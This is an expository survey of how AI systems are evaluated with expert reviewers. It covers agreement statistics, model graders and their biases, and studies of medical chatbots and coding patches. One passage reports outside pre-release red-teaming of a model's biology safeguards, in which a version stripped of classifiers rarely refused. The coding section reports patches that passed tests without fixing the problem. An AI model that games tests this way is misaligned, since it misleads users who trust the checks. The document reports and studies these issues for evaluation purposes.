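Reviewers also need written criteria, because otherwise one may give a 3 out of 5 to work that another would give a 4. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), AI safety researchers rated research proposals from 1 to 5. The instructions defined a 1 as comparable to the typical output of a language model and a 5 as comparable to a proposal from a full-time researcher.

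Reviewers should make their first judgements alone, so that a confident colleague doesn't sway them. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), three senior physicians judged a model's answers to 159 questions. None had helped to write the criteria, and none could see the others' judgements or those of the automated grader.

If reviewers are comparing several systems, they also shouldn't know which system produced which output. This can be hard to hide. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked professionals to compare work by AI models with work by people in their own occupation. The researchers removed the models' names from the files, but Grok sometimes referred to itself by name and OpenAI's models often used em dashes, so some graders may have guessed where the work came from.

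Finally, the organisers must decide what to do when reviewers disagree. In the clinical reasoning study, a fourth physician settled disagreements. The TASTE researchers discussed their ratings in pairs and then revised them. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) recommends keeping every reviewer's label instead of reducing the labels to one "correct" answer. Otherwise, a model that agrees with a minority of physicians looks the same as a model that is simply wrong.

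### Six epidemiologists and a data-extraction system

*Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews* (2026) describes an expert review of AgentSLR, a system that uses a language model to screen thousands of papers about a dangerous disease and extract three kinds of data: parameters such as the fatality rate, mathematical models of transmission, and records of outbreaks. Six epidemiologists graded the output it produced using OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The researchers expected each epidemiologist to spend up to 10 hours on the work over one to two weeks, or up to 60 hours in all.

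The researchers matched reviewers to data types and diseases by expertise, and drew the articles at random. The reviewer first checked that each article's text had converted properly from PDF. The reviewer then decided whether the article contained relevant data before looking at what the system had extracted, so that the system's answer could not influence the decision. Next, the reviewer rated the relevance of the extraction and marked each field as right or wrong. Finally, the reviewer rated the system's competence from 1 to 7, where 4 meant that the reviewer could use it with moderate supervision.

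| Type of data | Reviewers | Relevant extractions | Correct fields | Competence (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 4 | 66% | 77% | 4.2 |
| Transmission models | 3 | 40% | 83% | 2.8 |
| Outbreaks | 1 | 61% | 80% | 3.9 |

The reviewers considered the output a useful starting point that they could correct, and irrelevant extractions were usually easy to spot. They also found recurring faults. For example, the system sometimes failed to distinguish a paper's own findings from earlier ones it cited. The outbreak ratings are the least certain because they come from one person.

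The researchers also compared the system's output with decisions that epidemiologists had already made for published reviews. They used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed items and false alarms. The system scored 0.91 for detecting which articles contained transmission models, 0.66 for parameters and 0.61 for outbreaks. Yet the six reviewers judged most of its transmission-model extractions irrelevant.

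The two results measure different things. The comparison covered only whether an article contained a transmission model, and only for articles that both the system and the earlier experts had accepted. The six reviewers judged the extractions themselves, and may have seen articles that the system should have screened out. A developer with only the comparison would have thought that transmission models were the system's strongest area.

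The experts' earlier decisions also had flaws. Between 4% and 23% of their transmission-model records, depending on the disease, contained values that did not fit the standard format, and the researchers removed these before the comparison.

### Correcting agreement for chance

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of cases in which two reviewers give the same verdict. But reviewers who accept most outputs will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

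κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

Suppose two doctors each accept 70 of 100 chatbot answers and give the same verdict on 74. If their verdicts were unrelated, both would accept an answer with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and both would reject it with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so their expected agreement would be 0.58. Kappa is the share of the possible improvement over chance that the doctors achieved, which here is (0.74 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58), or about 0.38.

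Similar rates of agreement can give quite different kappas. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of a medical benchmark, two physicians agreed on 75.6% of 911 judgements, with a kappa of 0.51. These figures imply a chance agreement of only about 50%, compared with 58% for the two doctors, so the physicians' agreement exceeds chance by more.

Kappa can also be surprisingly low when nearly all the outputs are good. If the two doctors each accepted 95 of 100 answers and agreed on 92, kappa would be only 0.16. They would both accept 91 answers, but of the five that each rejected, only one would be the same. A hospital that wants to catch bad advice should worry about this, despite the 92% agreement.

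Medical evaluations often use macro F1 instead. If one reviewer's verdicts serve as the reference, the F1 score for "accept" is 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of answers that both accept, FP the number that only the other reviewer accepts, and FN the number that only the reference reviewer accepts. Macro F1 averages this score with the equivalent score for "reject", so rare rejections count as much as common acceptances. In the original example, both doctors accept 57 answers and both reject 17, which gives F1 scores of 0.81 for "accept" and 0.57 for "reject", and a macro F1 of 0.69.

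### Agreement in large evaluations

GDPval covers 44 occupations, and its tasks take a professional about seven hours on average. For 220 of these tasks, professionals compared two or more pieces of work without knowing who had produced each, and explained their choices. They agreed with one another 71% of the time. OpenAI trained an automated grader to imitate them, and it agreed with them 66% of the time.

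This five-point gap is larger than it looks because some agreement happens by chance. If graders always had to choose between two pieces of work, and each was equally likely to win, chance agreement would be 50%. The professionals' agreement would then be 21 points above chance and the automated grader's 16, about a quarter less. Ties would change these figures.

HealthBench, also from OpenAI, tests whether models' replies in health conversations meet written criteria. Its data include 29,511 judgements, each labelled "met" or "not met" by two to five physicians. *MeditronFO* (2026) compared each physician's labels with those of the others who labelled the same item and found a macro F1 of 0.672. Google's Gemma-4-31B scored 0.698 against the physicians' labels.

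*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* found that agreement between physicians ranged from 0.57 to 0.73 across HealthBench's themes. Physicians disagreed in about 22.5% of cases. They were more likely to disagree when a case had uncertainty that more information could have resolved, but this uncertainty explained only 3.4% of the variation, so most of the disagreement would remain even if the cases were better written.

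Experts agreed much less in TASTE, where the task is to judge which of two AI safety research proposals is better. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience rated 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Four people rated each proposal alone, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues measured how often a researcher's preferences matched those of the two people in the other pair.

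| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Baig and colleagues say that discussion combined with a filter for strong confidence raised agreement from 53% to 68%. But without the filter, agreement was slightly lower after discussion than before. The filter kept only 65 of the 353 comparisons made after discussion.

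The final benchmark is even more selective, with 92 pairs in which a strongly confident researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. The estimated human agreement on these pairs is 77%, but Baig and colleagues often had to combine scores from two people, one for each proposal, to get this figure. The estimate is 83% for the 50 of these pairs in which one other researcher had rated both proposals.

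The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the experts' labels 60% of the time, with a margin of error of about 10 points. Nearly all the other models scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. The next table compares these results with those of the other evaluations.

| Evaluation | Measure | Experts with one another | Models with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Agreement | 71% | 66% |
| HealthBench, full set | Macro F1 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
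| HealthBench, 52 cases in *JHealthBench-L* | Macro F1 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| TASTE | Agreement | 77% | 60% |

*The two HealthBench rows use different model graders.*

Experts can agree closely and still be wrong. Most of the experts who forecast the result of METR's first programming trial expected AI to save time, but the work took longer with it.

### Models in place of expert graders

The main reason to replace expert graders is that they are slow and expensive. For GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues collected nine comparisons per task for each model, or 1,980 across the 220 tasks, and a comparison took over an hour on average. If graders made each comparison separately, testing one model would take about 2,000 hours of professional time. An automated grader is much faster and cheaper, but Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human experts.

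A grader can agree with physicians more often than they agree with one another without having better medical judgement, so the HealthBench results do not show that a model can grade better than a physician. Suppose each physician independently gives the majority view 80% of the time. Two physicians will then agree 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time, while a grader that always gives the majority view will agree with each of them 80% of the time, even if that view is wrong.

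Results also depend on the choice of cases and grader. On the 52 HealthBench cases in *JHealthBench-L*, the model graders scored 0.667 to 0.674, below the physicians' 0.728. A developer should therefore compare a model grader with experts on the kind of cases it will grade, rather than rely on an average from elsewhere.

Even a grader that agrees well with experts can distort scores. *MeditronFO* used Gemma-4-31B to regrade gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI had already graded with GPT-4.1. On one part of HealthBench, Gemma gave gpt-oss-120b a score 6.4 points lower than GPT-4.1 had. On the full benchmark and its hard subset, gpt-oss-120b scored higher when it used little reasoning and Gemma graded it than when it used a lot and GPT-4.1 graded it. Because the difference went in both directions, no single correction could make the scores comparable. A buyer can fairly compare two chatbots' scores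 only if the same grader produced both.

Model graders also have biases. In TASTE, reversing the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability of preferring one of them by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to focus on this. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question.

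A grader may also favour models from its own developer. When the grader and a tested model share a developer, *JHealthBench-L* also reports that model's rank under a second grader.

Developers need a rule for deciding whether a model grader is good enough, but a lenient rule can hide the grader's weaknesses. In the clinical reasoning study, the grader passes if its macro F1 reaches the lower quartile of the physicians' scores, or if its 95% confidence interval includes the physicians' average. The second condition is easier to meet with less data, because small samples produce wide intervals. Requiring the grader to be worse than physicians by no more than a fixed margin, as the Swedish screening trial did for its AI procedure, would avoid this problem.

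The evidence supports using model graders for some tasks but not others. The hospital could have a model check every conversation for missing safety warnings, provided that doctors also grade a random sample. If doctors saw only the conversations the model flagged, they would never find the failures it missed. For judging research proposals, the TASTE results give little reason to trust a model on its own.

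### Outside assessment of a safety case

Specialists need more than a collection of outputs to assess a developer's safety case. Burugupalli and colleagues recommend that the evidence for an AI agent cover its intended use, safeguards and behaviour in tests. The evidence should also let a reviewer reconstruct what the agent did, including which sources and tools it used and which decisions it left to people.

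Developers of large language models also bring in outside organisations to test their safeguards directly. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes testing whether an OpenAI model could help someone misuse biology. The assessors got access on October 26 and reported preliminary findings four days later. They received updated versions on November 6 and delivered their final report on November 13, four days before the public release.

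OpenAI gave SecureBio several versions of the same model. One had all its production safeguards. Another lacked the separate classifiers that screen for dangerous biology, so only the model's own training could make it refuse. A third had neither the classifiers nor the training to refuse. In a test about evading screening, an early version without the classifiers rarely refused. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request.

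The assessors needed the special access to discover that one layer of protection was weak, because the versions with full safeguards refused throughout. The weakness would have mattered if an attacker had found a way past the classifiers.

OpenAI could act on the findings before releasing the model, but the public could not read them until SecureBio published its summary and a full technical report on December 2, about two weeks after the release. The assessment covered only biological misuse, which is one part of the safety case for a general-purpose model.

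### What experts notice and what a short review misses

Experts can judge how serious an error is. A misspelt drug name and a missed symptom of a stroke might each count as one failed criterion, but a doctor knows that the missed symptom is more likely to kill someone. The fire officers made the same kind of judgement when they separated tolerable delays from intolerable ones.

Experts can also tell whether a correct answer is relevant. Epidemiologists found that 83% of the fields in AgentSLR's transmission-model records were correct, but that most of the records should not have been included. Similarly, software maintainers may reject code that passes every automated test.

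Experts may also notice missing requirements. Burugupalli and colleagues' interviews include an example of software that ranks hospitals as sites for a drug trial. The software might read the trial's requirements correctly and retrieve accurate records of past recruitment, yet still produce a misleading ranking because nobody passed on how many patients each hospital can take now. Testing each step against its specification would not reveal the problem. The engineers who audited SWE-Bench Pro found similar gaps in the benchmark's instructions.

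Written comments can make these judgements more useful to developers. GDPval's graders explained why they preferred one piece of work to another, and their reasons showed that GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting. The researchers then prompted the model to check its layouts. The share of its PowerPoint files with serious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%, and its win rate rose by five percentage points.

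A short review is much less likely to find rare failures than common ones. If doctors read 50 randomly chosen conversations and find no dangerous advice, they can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 6% of conversations contain it. A demonstration provides even less evidence about failure rates, because the developer usually chooses the scenarios. Myllyaho and colleagues warn that a brief session may miss problems in important scenarios, and that a complex system can take a long time to present properly. A second session may also be hard to schedule if the experts have other jobs.

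Reviewers can also miss failures in work they are not shown. AgentSLR discards most papers before it extracts any data, and the six epidemiologists graded only extractions from papers that had passed this screening. In a separate comparison with earlier expert decisions, the automatic screening kept only 81% of the papers it should have, so the six reviewers never saw extractions from the other 19%.

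## Why expert review is rarely reported as validation

Experts now grade the output of many language models, but expert review hardly appears in older research on validating AI systems. Myllyaho and colleagues counted 104 uses of a validation method in 90 papers, and only three were expert opinion. The papers on the emergency-planning tool and on a system that monitors professional drivers' mental state from their heartbeat used expert opinion alone. The third paper, on software that schedules work in a factory for aircraft engine blades, also used a trial and model-centred validation.

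The reviewers did not investigate why the number was so low, so any explanation is an inference. They counted only what authors reported, and developers may consult experts without writing about it. Similarly, the papers did not mention ordinary software tests, such as tests of a single component, but the reviewers think some developers probably ran them.

### Practical obstacles

Myllyaho and colleagues mention obstacles such as scheduling sessions with outside experts and presenting a complex system to them, but they do not say that these obstacles caused the low count.

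Expert review need not take much of the experts' time. The six epidemiologists who graded AgentSLR were expected to need no more than 60 hours in total. In *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* (2026), two experts spent about 15 hours each. Many field trials take far longer. The reviewers also say that expert sessions probably have the same problems as trials, yet 55 of the 90 papers used a trial. One difference is that a team can often run a trial by itself. Engineers can test a robot, for instance, without asking for an outsider's time.

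The systems' tasks may explain more. In 31 of the 90 papers, the system performed a recognition or classification task, such as judging whether a crop was ripe. Researchers can usually score such a system by counting its correct answers. Only six papers described decision-support tools, whose advice may have no single correct answer. One of those six described the emergency-planning tool that the fire officers reviewed.

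### The review's selection rules

The search terms may have excluded some expert reviews. The title, keywords or abstract had to include "validation", together with "verification", "testing" or "v-model" (a way of organising software development). They also had to include "user", "customer", "industrial" or "industry". A paper in which physicians "evaluated" a tool for "patients" could easily fail both requirements. Only seven of the 90 papers were medical, and none of them used expert opinion.

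The reviewers also excluded papers shorter than six pages and papers from workshops, symposia and other minor venues. This may have removed some expert reviews of early prototypes, for which the reviewers consider expert feedback especially useful. They point out that authors often expand workshop papers into full ones, but the full paper may report a later trial instead of the expert review.

Finally, the reviewers graded the remaining 142 papers on a six-level scale of evidence and kept the 90 at level 4 or above. This excluded level 3, which covered papers whose evidence was "a domain expert's preferences of how things should be", such as untested general guidelines. A paper based on expert review could still reach level 4 if the experts examined a system under realistic conditions. Two of the three expert-opinion papers were at level 4, and the third, on the factory scheduler, was at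 level 6 because a company was using the system.

The review does not report how many of the 52 papers dropped at this stage were at level 3. For expert opinion to match the 15 papers with model-centred validation, 12 of the 52 would have to be expert reviews, and none of the 52 could add to the model-centred total. That is possible, but level 3 was only one of three excluded levels. The others covered papers with no evidence and papers that used heavily simplified systems or arbitrary tests.

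*Requirements engineering for software product lines* (Alves, Niu and colleagues, 2010), the earlier review that the six-level scale comes from, gives some idea of what such a cut-off does. It assessed 49 methods for planning families of related software products and kept papers at every level. About 13 of the methods (27%) had support from expert opinion or observation. At least seven of these also had evidence from academic or industrial studies, so they would have passed a cut-off at level 4. At most 26 of the 49 methods would have passed, so at least 27% of those passing would still have had support from expert opinion or observation.

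The cut-off would also have removed many methods with other weak evidence, such as toy examples, so the share would not have fallen. The 27% covers methods that were not AI and combines opinion with observation, so it is not an estimate for AI systems. But it suggests that the cut-off alone is unlikely to explain a figure as low as three papers in 90.

### The low rank of expert opinion

Researchers may also avoid presenting expert opinion as proof because rankings of evidence place it low. The medical ranking by Phillips, Ball and colleagues (2009) puts "expert opinion without explicit critical appraisal" in its lowest level. Kitchenham's *Guidelines for performing Systematic Literature Reviews in Software Engineering* (2007) describes similar medical rankings for software researchers and says reviewers can use them to limit which studies they include. Alves and colleagues adapted Kitchenham's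 version, placing expert opinion above toy examples but below academic and industrial studies. Myllyaho and colleagues then used the adapted scale to select papers.

An author who expects reviewers to discount opinion has a reason to emphasise a trial or a benchmark score and to describe experts' comments as feedback. None of these works tests whether authors do this. *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* declines to treat its two experts' judgements as "definitive validation", but it mentions possible bias rather than a ranking of types of evidence. Both experts were co-authors, although neither had helped to produce the material they judged.

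"Opinion" in the medical ranking also means something different from the structured reviews now common in AI. A doctor who says that the hospital's chatbot will help patients because the idea seems sensible is giving an opinion in the ranking's sense. If three doctors score 200 of the chatbot's answers against written criteria, without knowing which system wrote them, they produce data that others can check. Their scores may still predict patient outcomes poorly, but the phrase "without explicit critical appraisal" does not fairly describe them.

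A single ranking may not suit every question either. Kitchenham reports that Petticrew and Roberts, who wrote a guide to reviews in the social sciences, argue that a qualitative study is better than a randomised experiment for finding out whether practitioners consider a new technology appropriate for their work. The fire officers' interviews addressed a question of this kind. Expert judgement has support within health care too. JBI's *Evidence from expert opinion Definition* says health professionals recognise that using evidence without clinical judgement "falls far short of best practice".

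### Expert judgement under other names

Some studies that depend on expert judgement are classified under another method. For example, Myllyaho and colleagues classified the study of the attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder game as a trial, although the medical diagnoses used to check the game are expert judgements. They classified the driver-monitoring study as expert opinion, although it also seems to have compared a system's decisions with an expert's. They counted only three expert-opinion studies, so reclassifying three trials like the game study would double the total.

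Experts also supply the reference answers for many tests of models. *Large Language Models Using Clinical Text in Pediatrics* reviewed 40 studies, of which 33 compared models' answers with labels written by people. Clinicians wrote the labels in 22 of these studies, trained non-experts such as medical students wrote them in 10, and one study did not report who wrote them. Under the 2021 classification, most of these studies would probably count as model-centred validation.

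Reference labels cannot fully replace expert review of a model's output. A clinician who labels a child's record may never see the model's answer, and so can't judge how serious its errors are.

In other studies, experts help check an automated grader. For *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, six clinicians rated 90 chatbot conversations, with three clinicians rating each one, without knowing which chatbot had produced it. Four language models then graded the conversations using the same questions and instructions. If developers later use only the automated grader, their results will look like ordinary benchmark scores, even though clinicians' judgements are the basis for trusting the grader.

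### Newer counts

More recent reviews do not settle whether expert review is still rare. Lisaru and Kifor (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Software Testing and Beyond*, cover 72 papers from 2015 to 2025 and call expert-opinion validation rare, but they cite the 2021 review for this rather than reporting a new finding. Their categories of evidence, such as "laboratory/simulation" and "industrial", do not include expert opinion. Only 15 of the 72 papers were mainly about testing AI systems, and the review excluded papers with fewer than two citations, which made the newest research less likely to be included.

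*A Survey on Artificial Intelligence Assurance* (Batarseh, Freeman and Huang, 2021) is broader but no easier to compare. Its search of work from 1985 to 2021 identified more than 200 papers with methods, which it groups by branch of AI rather than by validation method. It also defines validation as checking whether a system satisfies specified requirements, which is closer to what Myllyaho and colleagues call verification.

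Some reviews of narrower fields do count human or expert evaluation. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) found that 128 papers on making AI decisions understandable, or 0.7% of those reviewed, had tested their explanations on people. Expert review must be rarer in this field, because many of the 128 studies recruited students. But most of the papers reviewed never claimed that people could understand their explanations. Among the 237 that did, a little over half reported an evaluation with people.

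Expert evaluation is much more common among the 19 studies of systems that process medical speech reviewed in *Automatic Speech Recognition in Healthcare in the Post-LLM Era*. Twelve of the studies went beyond an internal test set, most often by asking clinicians or other domain experts to assess the output (eight studies).

| Review | Papers | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myllyaho and colleagues | 90 on practical AI systems | Outside specialists judge the system | 3 (3%) |
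| *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* | About 18,000 on explainable AI | People of any kind test the explanations | 128 (0.7%) |
| *Automatic Speech Recognition in Healthcare in the Post-LLM Era* | 19 on medical speech systems | Clinicians or other experts assess the output | 8 (42%) |
| *Large Language Models Using Clinical Text in Pediatrics* | 40 on children's clinical records | Clinicians write the reference labels | 22 (55%) |

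The rows measure different things, so they do not show a rise from 3% to 42%. The two reviews with high figures cover only health care, where researchers can often find clinicians among their colleagues. The 2021 review covers many fields, and about a third of its papers are about robots or cars.

The speech review supports the idea that a system's task affects how researchers test it. Many of the systems turned speech into text, then used a language model to write something from it, such as a clinical note. Human evaluators took part in the language-model stage in 14 of the 19 studies, substantially more often than in the speech-recognition stage. Researchers can automatically compare a transcript with the correct words, but judging whether a clinical note is complete and appropriate requires medical knowledge. As more AI systems produce long written answers, expert review may become more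 common even if its place in the rankings doesn't change.

Health researchers already present expert review as a method in its own right. *Clinical Large Language Model Evaluation by Expert Review (CLEVER)* bases an evaluation framework on it, partly because medical experts answered 82.3% of a set of questions correctly, compared with 64.3% for Claude 3 and 55.8% for GPT-4. That argument is now weaker because both models are far behind those of late 2026. The paper's other argument, that experts can recognise potentially harmful advice, does not depend on their outscoring the model.

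Expert review can also be a step before a trial with patients. In *Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Large Language Models for Postoperative Decision Support*, three clinicians scored every answer from systems meant to advise people after surgery, without knowing which system had produced it. The researchers call such a review a common strategy in the pilot phase of clinical AI.

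Many of these expert reviews use small panels. *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* covers 26 clinical studies and 45 in public health. In the clinical studies, panels of one or two people were as common as panels of three to five, and most panels consisted of clinicians from a single specialty. The paper covers only studies that used human evaluators, so it cannot show how common expert evaluation is.

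A large panel can still produce narrow evidence. For *CDTD-Agent*, a system that recommends diabetes care, 30 senior clinicians, who did not know the sources, scored advice from the system, three other models and two physicians. All the advice concerned the same patient case, so the study shows fairly well what senior clinicians thought of the system's advice on that case but provides very little evidence about how it would advise other patients.

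## Studies that applied several methods to the same system

When two studies use different methods on different systems, either the method or the system could explain a difference in their results. A few research teams have avoided this problem by testing the same system in several ways. Three of these comparisons cover medical advice, programming, and everyday tasks such as planning a meal. In each one, the easiest test disagreed with the results from people, though not always in the same direction.

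### Medical chatbots, from exam questions to people

Bean and colleagues tested three medical chatbots in four ways. They had people act out ten illnesses while consulting a chatbot, gave the chatbots the full scenarios, asked them exam questions about related illnesses, and had another language model play the patient.

Each participant had to choose the kind of care the patient in the scenario needed, with five options from staying at home to calling an ambulance. They also had to say which medical conditions had led to that choice. The table gives averages across the three models.

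| Test | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right care |
|---|---|---|
| Model with the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patient using a model | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using a model | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The gap between the models and the people using them is much larger for naming conditions than for choosing care. The control group, who mostly used search engines or health websites, had 1.76 times the chatbot users' odds of naming a relevant condition. If 33% of the chatbot users had named one, about 46% of the control group would have. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they chose the right care, which matters more for what happens to a patient next.

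### Where GPT-4o's correct answers were lost

GPT-4o named a relevant condition in 94.7% of cases when it had the full scenario, but in 65.7% of cases when it was talking with participants. Fewer than 34.5% of those participants' final answers included one. More than half of the total drop therefore occurred between the conversation and the participant's answer.

To investigate the causes, the researchers read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out important information, and only seven of those users mentioned more symptoms later. Small omissions could change the advice. Two people given the scenario of bleeding around the brain told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o recommended emergency care to the one who added that the headache had come on suddenly, and told the other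 to lie down in a dark room.

Missing symptoms may explain only part of the drop from 94.7% to 65.7%. In the test without people, the researchers asked the model for all the relevant conditions. A participant might have asked only where to go for help, which might have made the model less likely to name a condition.

Participants also had trouble choosing among the models' suggestions. The three models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were relevant, only slightly better than if they had picked suggestions at random. One participant explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

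A hospital could take the same three measurements in a mock trial of its own chatbot. If relevant conditions rarely come up in the conversations, the chatbot may need to ask more questions. If they come up but patients ignore them, the hospital should improve how the chatbot presents its advice.

### How well the cheaper tests predicted the results with people

For the exam test, Bean and colleagues selected 236 questions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. They compared each model's score on questions about an illness with the success rate of people who had used that model for the same illness. The exam score was higher in 56 of 60 comparisons. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while fewer than 20% of its users succeeded.

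The researchers describe the exam scores and the human results as "largely uncorrelated", but do not give a coefficient. Some of the exam scores were very imprecise, which can hide a real correlation. The tinnitus score, for example, was based on only six questions, so a single answer changed it by 17 percentage points. The evidence that exam scores overestimate people's success is therefore stronger than the evidence that they are unrelated to it.

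The researchers ran 300 conversations with simulated patients, all played by GPT-4o, and calculated regression slopes across the ten scenarios. A slope of 1 would mean that people did 10 points better on average in scenarios where simulated patients did 10 points better, while a slope of 0 would mean that the simulated results would not help predict which scenarios people found hard.

| Model giving advice | Slope for choosing care | Slope for naming a condition |
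|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 ± 0.25 | −0.01 ± 0.34 |
| Llama 3 | 0.31 ± 0.31 | −0.17 ± 0.29 |
| Command R+ | 0.20 ± 0.38 | −0.01 ± 0.51 |

The intervals are wide because each slope is based on only ten scenarios. Some are consistent with a moderate relationship, but none includes 1. The simulated patients also behaved too uniformly. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right care or all ten chose the wrong care. As in the customer service studies, replacing people with a language model raised the success rate.

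The experiment has several limits. Participants used the models between August and October 2024, and those models are now outdated. The researchers paid each participant £2.25 to act out common illnesses. They registered their plan for the human experiment in advance but added the tests without people afterwards.

### Newer studies of health chatbots

In Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won’t make you better at diagnosing yourself*, members of the research team write that studies of newer chatbots suggest the same problems remain. Those studies concern triage (deciding how urgently someone needs care), and a triage study repeats the experiment only if people use the chatbot. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested OpenAI's health product on 60 written case descriptions. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*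 (2026) attributes part of the failure in such tests to their format. Neither study had human participants, so neither can show whether people now get better results from a chatbot.

In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues at Google (2026) studied people with real symptoms. Between June 2025 and April 2026, 13,917 Fitbit app users described their symptoms to one of five randomly assigned versions of a chatbot based on Gemini 2.0 Flash. One version let the user guide the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four were designed to draw out more information, using either standard medical questions or questions the model chose.

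The researchers counted the chatbot as correct if one of its top five suggestions matched the diagnosis that a participant reported receiving from a health professional. The four interviewing versions were on average about 28% more accurate than the user-guided one. The versions with standard questions were correct in 77.5% of cases and those that chose their own questions in 72.1%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

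This suggests that a chatbot can obtain much of the information that users would otherwise leave out. But the study measured the accuracy of the chatbot's list, not what users concluded from it, so it could not detect the second half of GPT-4o's loss. Only 1,228 participants (9%) reported a professional diagnosis. People who saw a professional may have had different illnesses from those who did not, although the researchers found only small differences in demographics and types of illness.

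### Code that passes tests and code that maintainers accept

In March 2026 METR compared SWE-bench Verified's automated grader with the judgement of maintainers, the programmers who decide which changes to accept into an open-source project. Four maintainers reviewed 296 code changes written by AI, of which 265 had passed the grader and 31 had failed. The changes came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5, and covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks and three of its 12 projects.

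METR asked the maintainers to review the patches as they normally would, without telling them who or what had written each one. However, the maintainers did not have their usual automated checks, and METR told them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the models.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had accepted years earlier, and accepted only 68% of them. Some of the disagreement was probably a matter of taste, since they rated about 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to being acceptable. A project's standards can also change over time.

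To allow for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. If maintainers accepted a model's patches for 34% of tasks, its adjusted score was 50%. The automated grader passed all the human patches, so its scores did not need adjusting.

The maintainers' scores averaged 24.2 percentage points below the grader's after the adjustment and 34.9 points below without it. These gaps imply that the models passed the grader on roughly 58% of tasks, while the maintainers accepted patches for about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment.

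The adjusted gap is less certain than the unadjusted one because the 68% is based on only 47 patches and has a margin of error of about 13 points. The gap would be about 16 points if the true figure were 55%, and about 30 if it were 81%. The adjustment also assumes that the maintainers were too strict with human and AI patches to the same degree.

METR also assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the grader. The 31 failed patches, from 27 tasks, gave this some support, because the grader wrongly rejected a valid patch in only one task. But METR did not choose these patches at random, and OpenAI's audit found serious faults in many of the benchmark's tasks. If the grader rejected more good patches than METR assumed, the true gap is smaller.

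### Why the maintainers rejected patches

The maintainers gave a main reason for rejecting each patch. Some patches did not solve the problem, some broke other code, and some worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Those that worked may need only some editing, but a patch that passes the tests without fixing the problem can mislead a user who trusts the tests.

The reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the grader much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more patches that passed without solving the problem. Claude Opus 4 had a similar acceptance rate to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but more of its rejected patches failed only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in code quality. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than the Anthropic models'.

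METR also estimated each model's time horizon, which is the length of task that the model can complete with a 50% success rate. Task length is measured by how long the task would take a person.

| Model | Time horizon by the grader | Time horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
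| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

GPT-5 ranked second by the grader's results but tied for last by the maintainers' decisions. These estimates are unstable because the benchmark's tasks cover a narrow range of lengths, and METR is confident only in the general finding that the grader gives much longer time horizons than the maintainers' decisions do. It is also unclear whether the gap is growing. The maintainers' adjusted scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the grader's, but with a standard error of 5.5 points. When METR included only models that were the best available when released, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

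METR does not interpret the gap as a limit on what the models can do. Each model had one attempt and no comments from the maintainers, whereas a human programmer can usually revise a rejected patch. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the complaints about code quality. METR does warn against assuming that a model with a score of 60% could resolve 60% of real problems without further help. A fairer comparison with human programmers would measure how long each takes to produce an acceptable patch, including revisions.

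### Three kinds of testing in the ARIA pilot

NIST designed its programme Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) to combine model testing, red teaming and field testing. According to NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024), model testing would confirm an application's claimed capabilities, while field testing would investigate how people engage with it in regular use. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025) report in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* that five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot.

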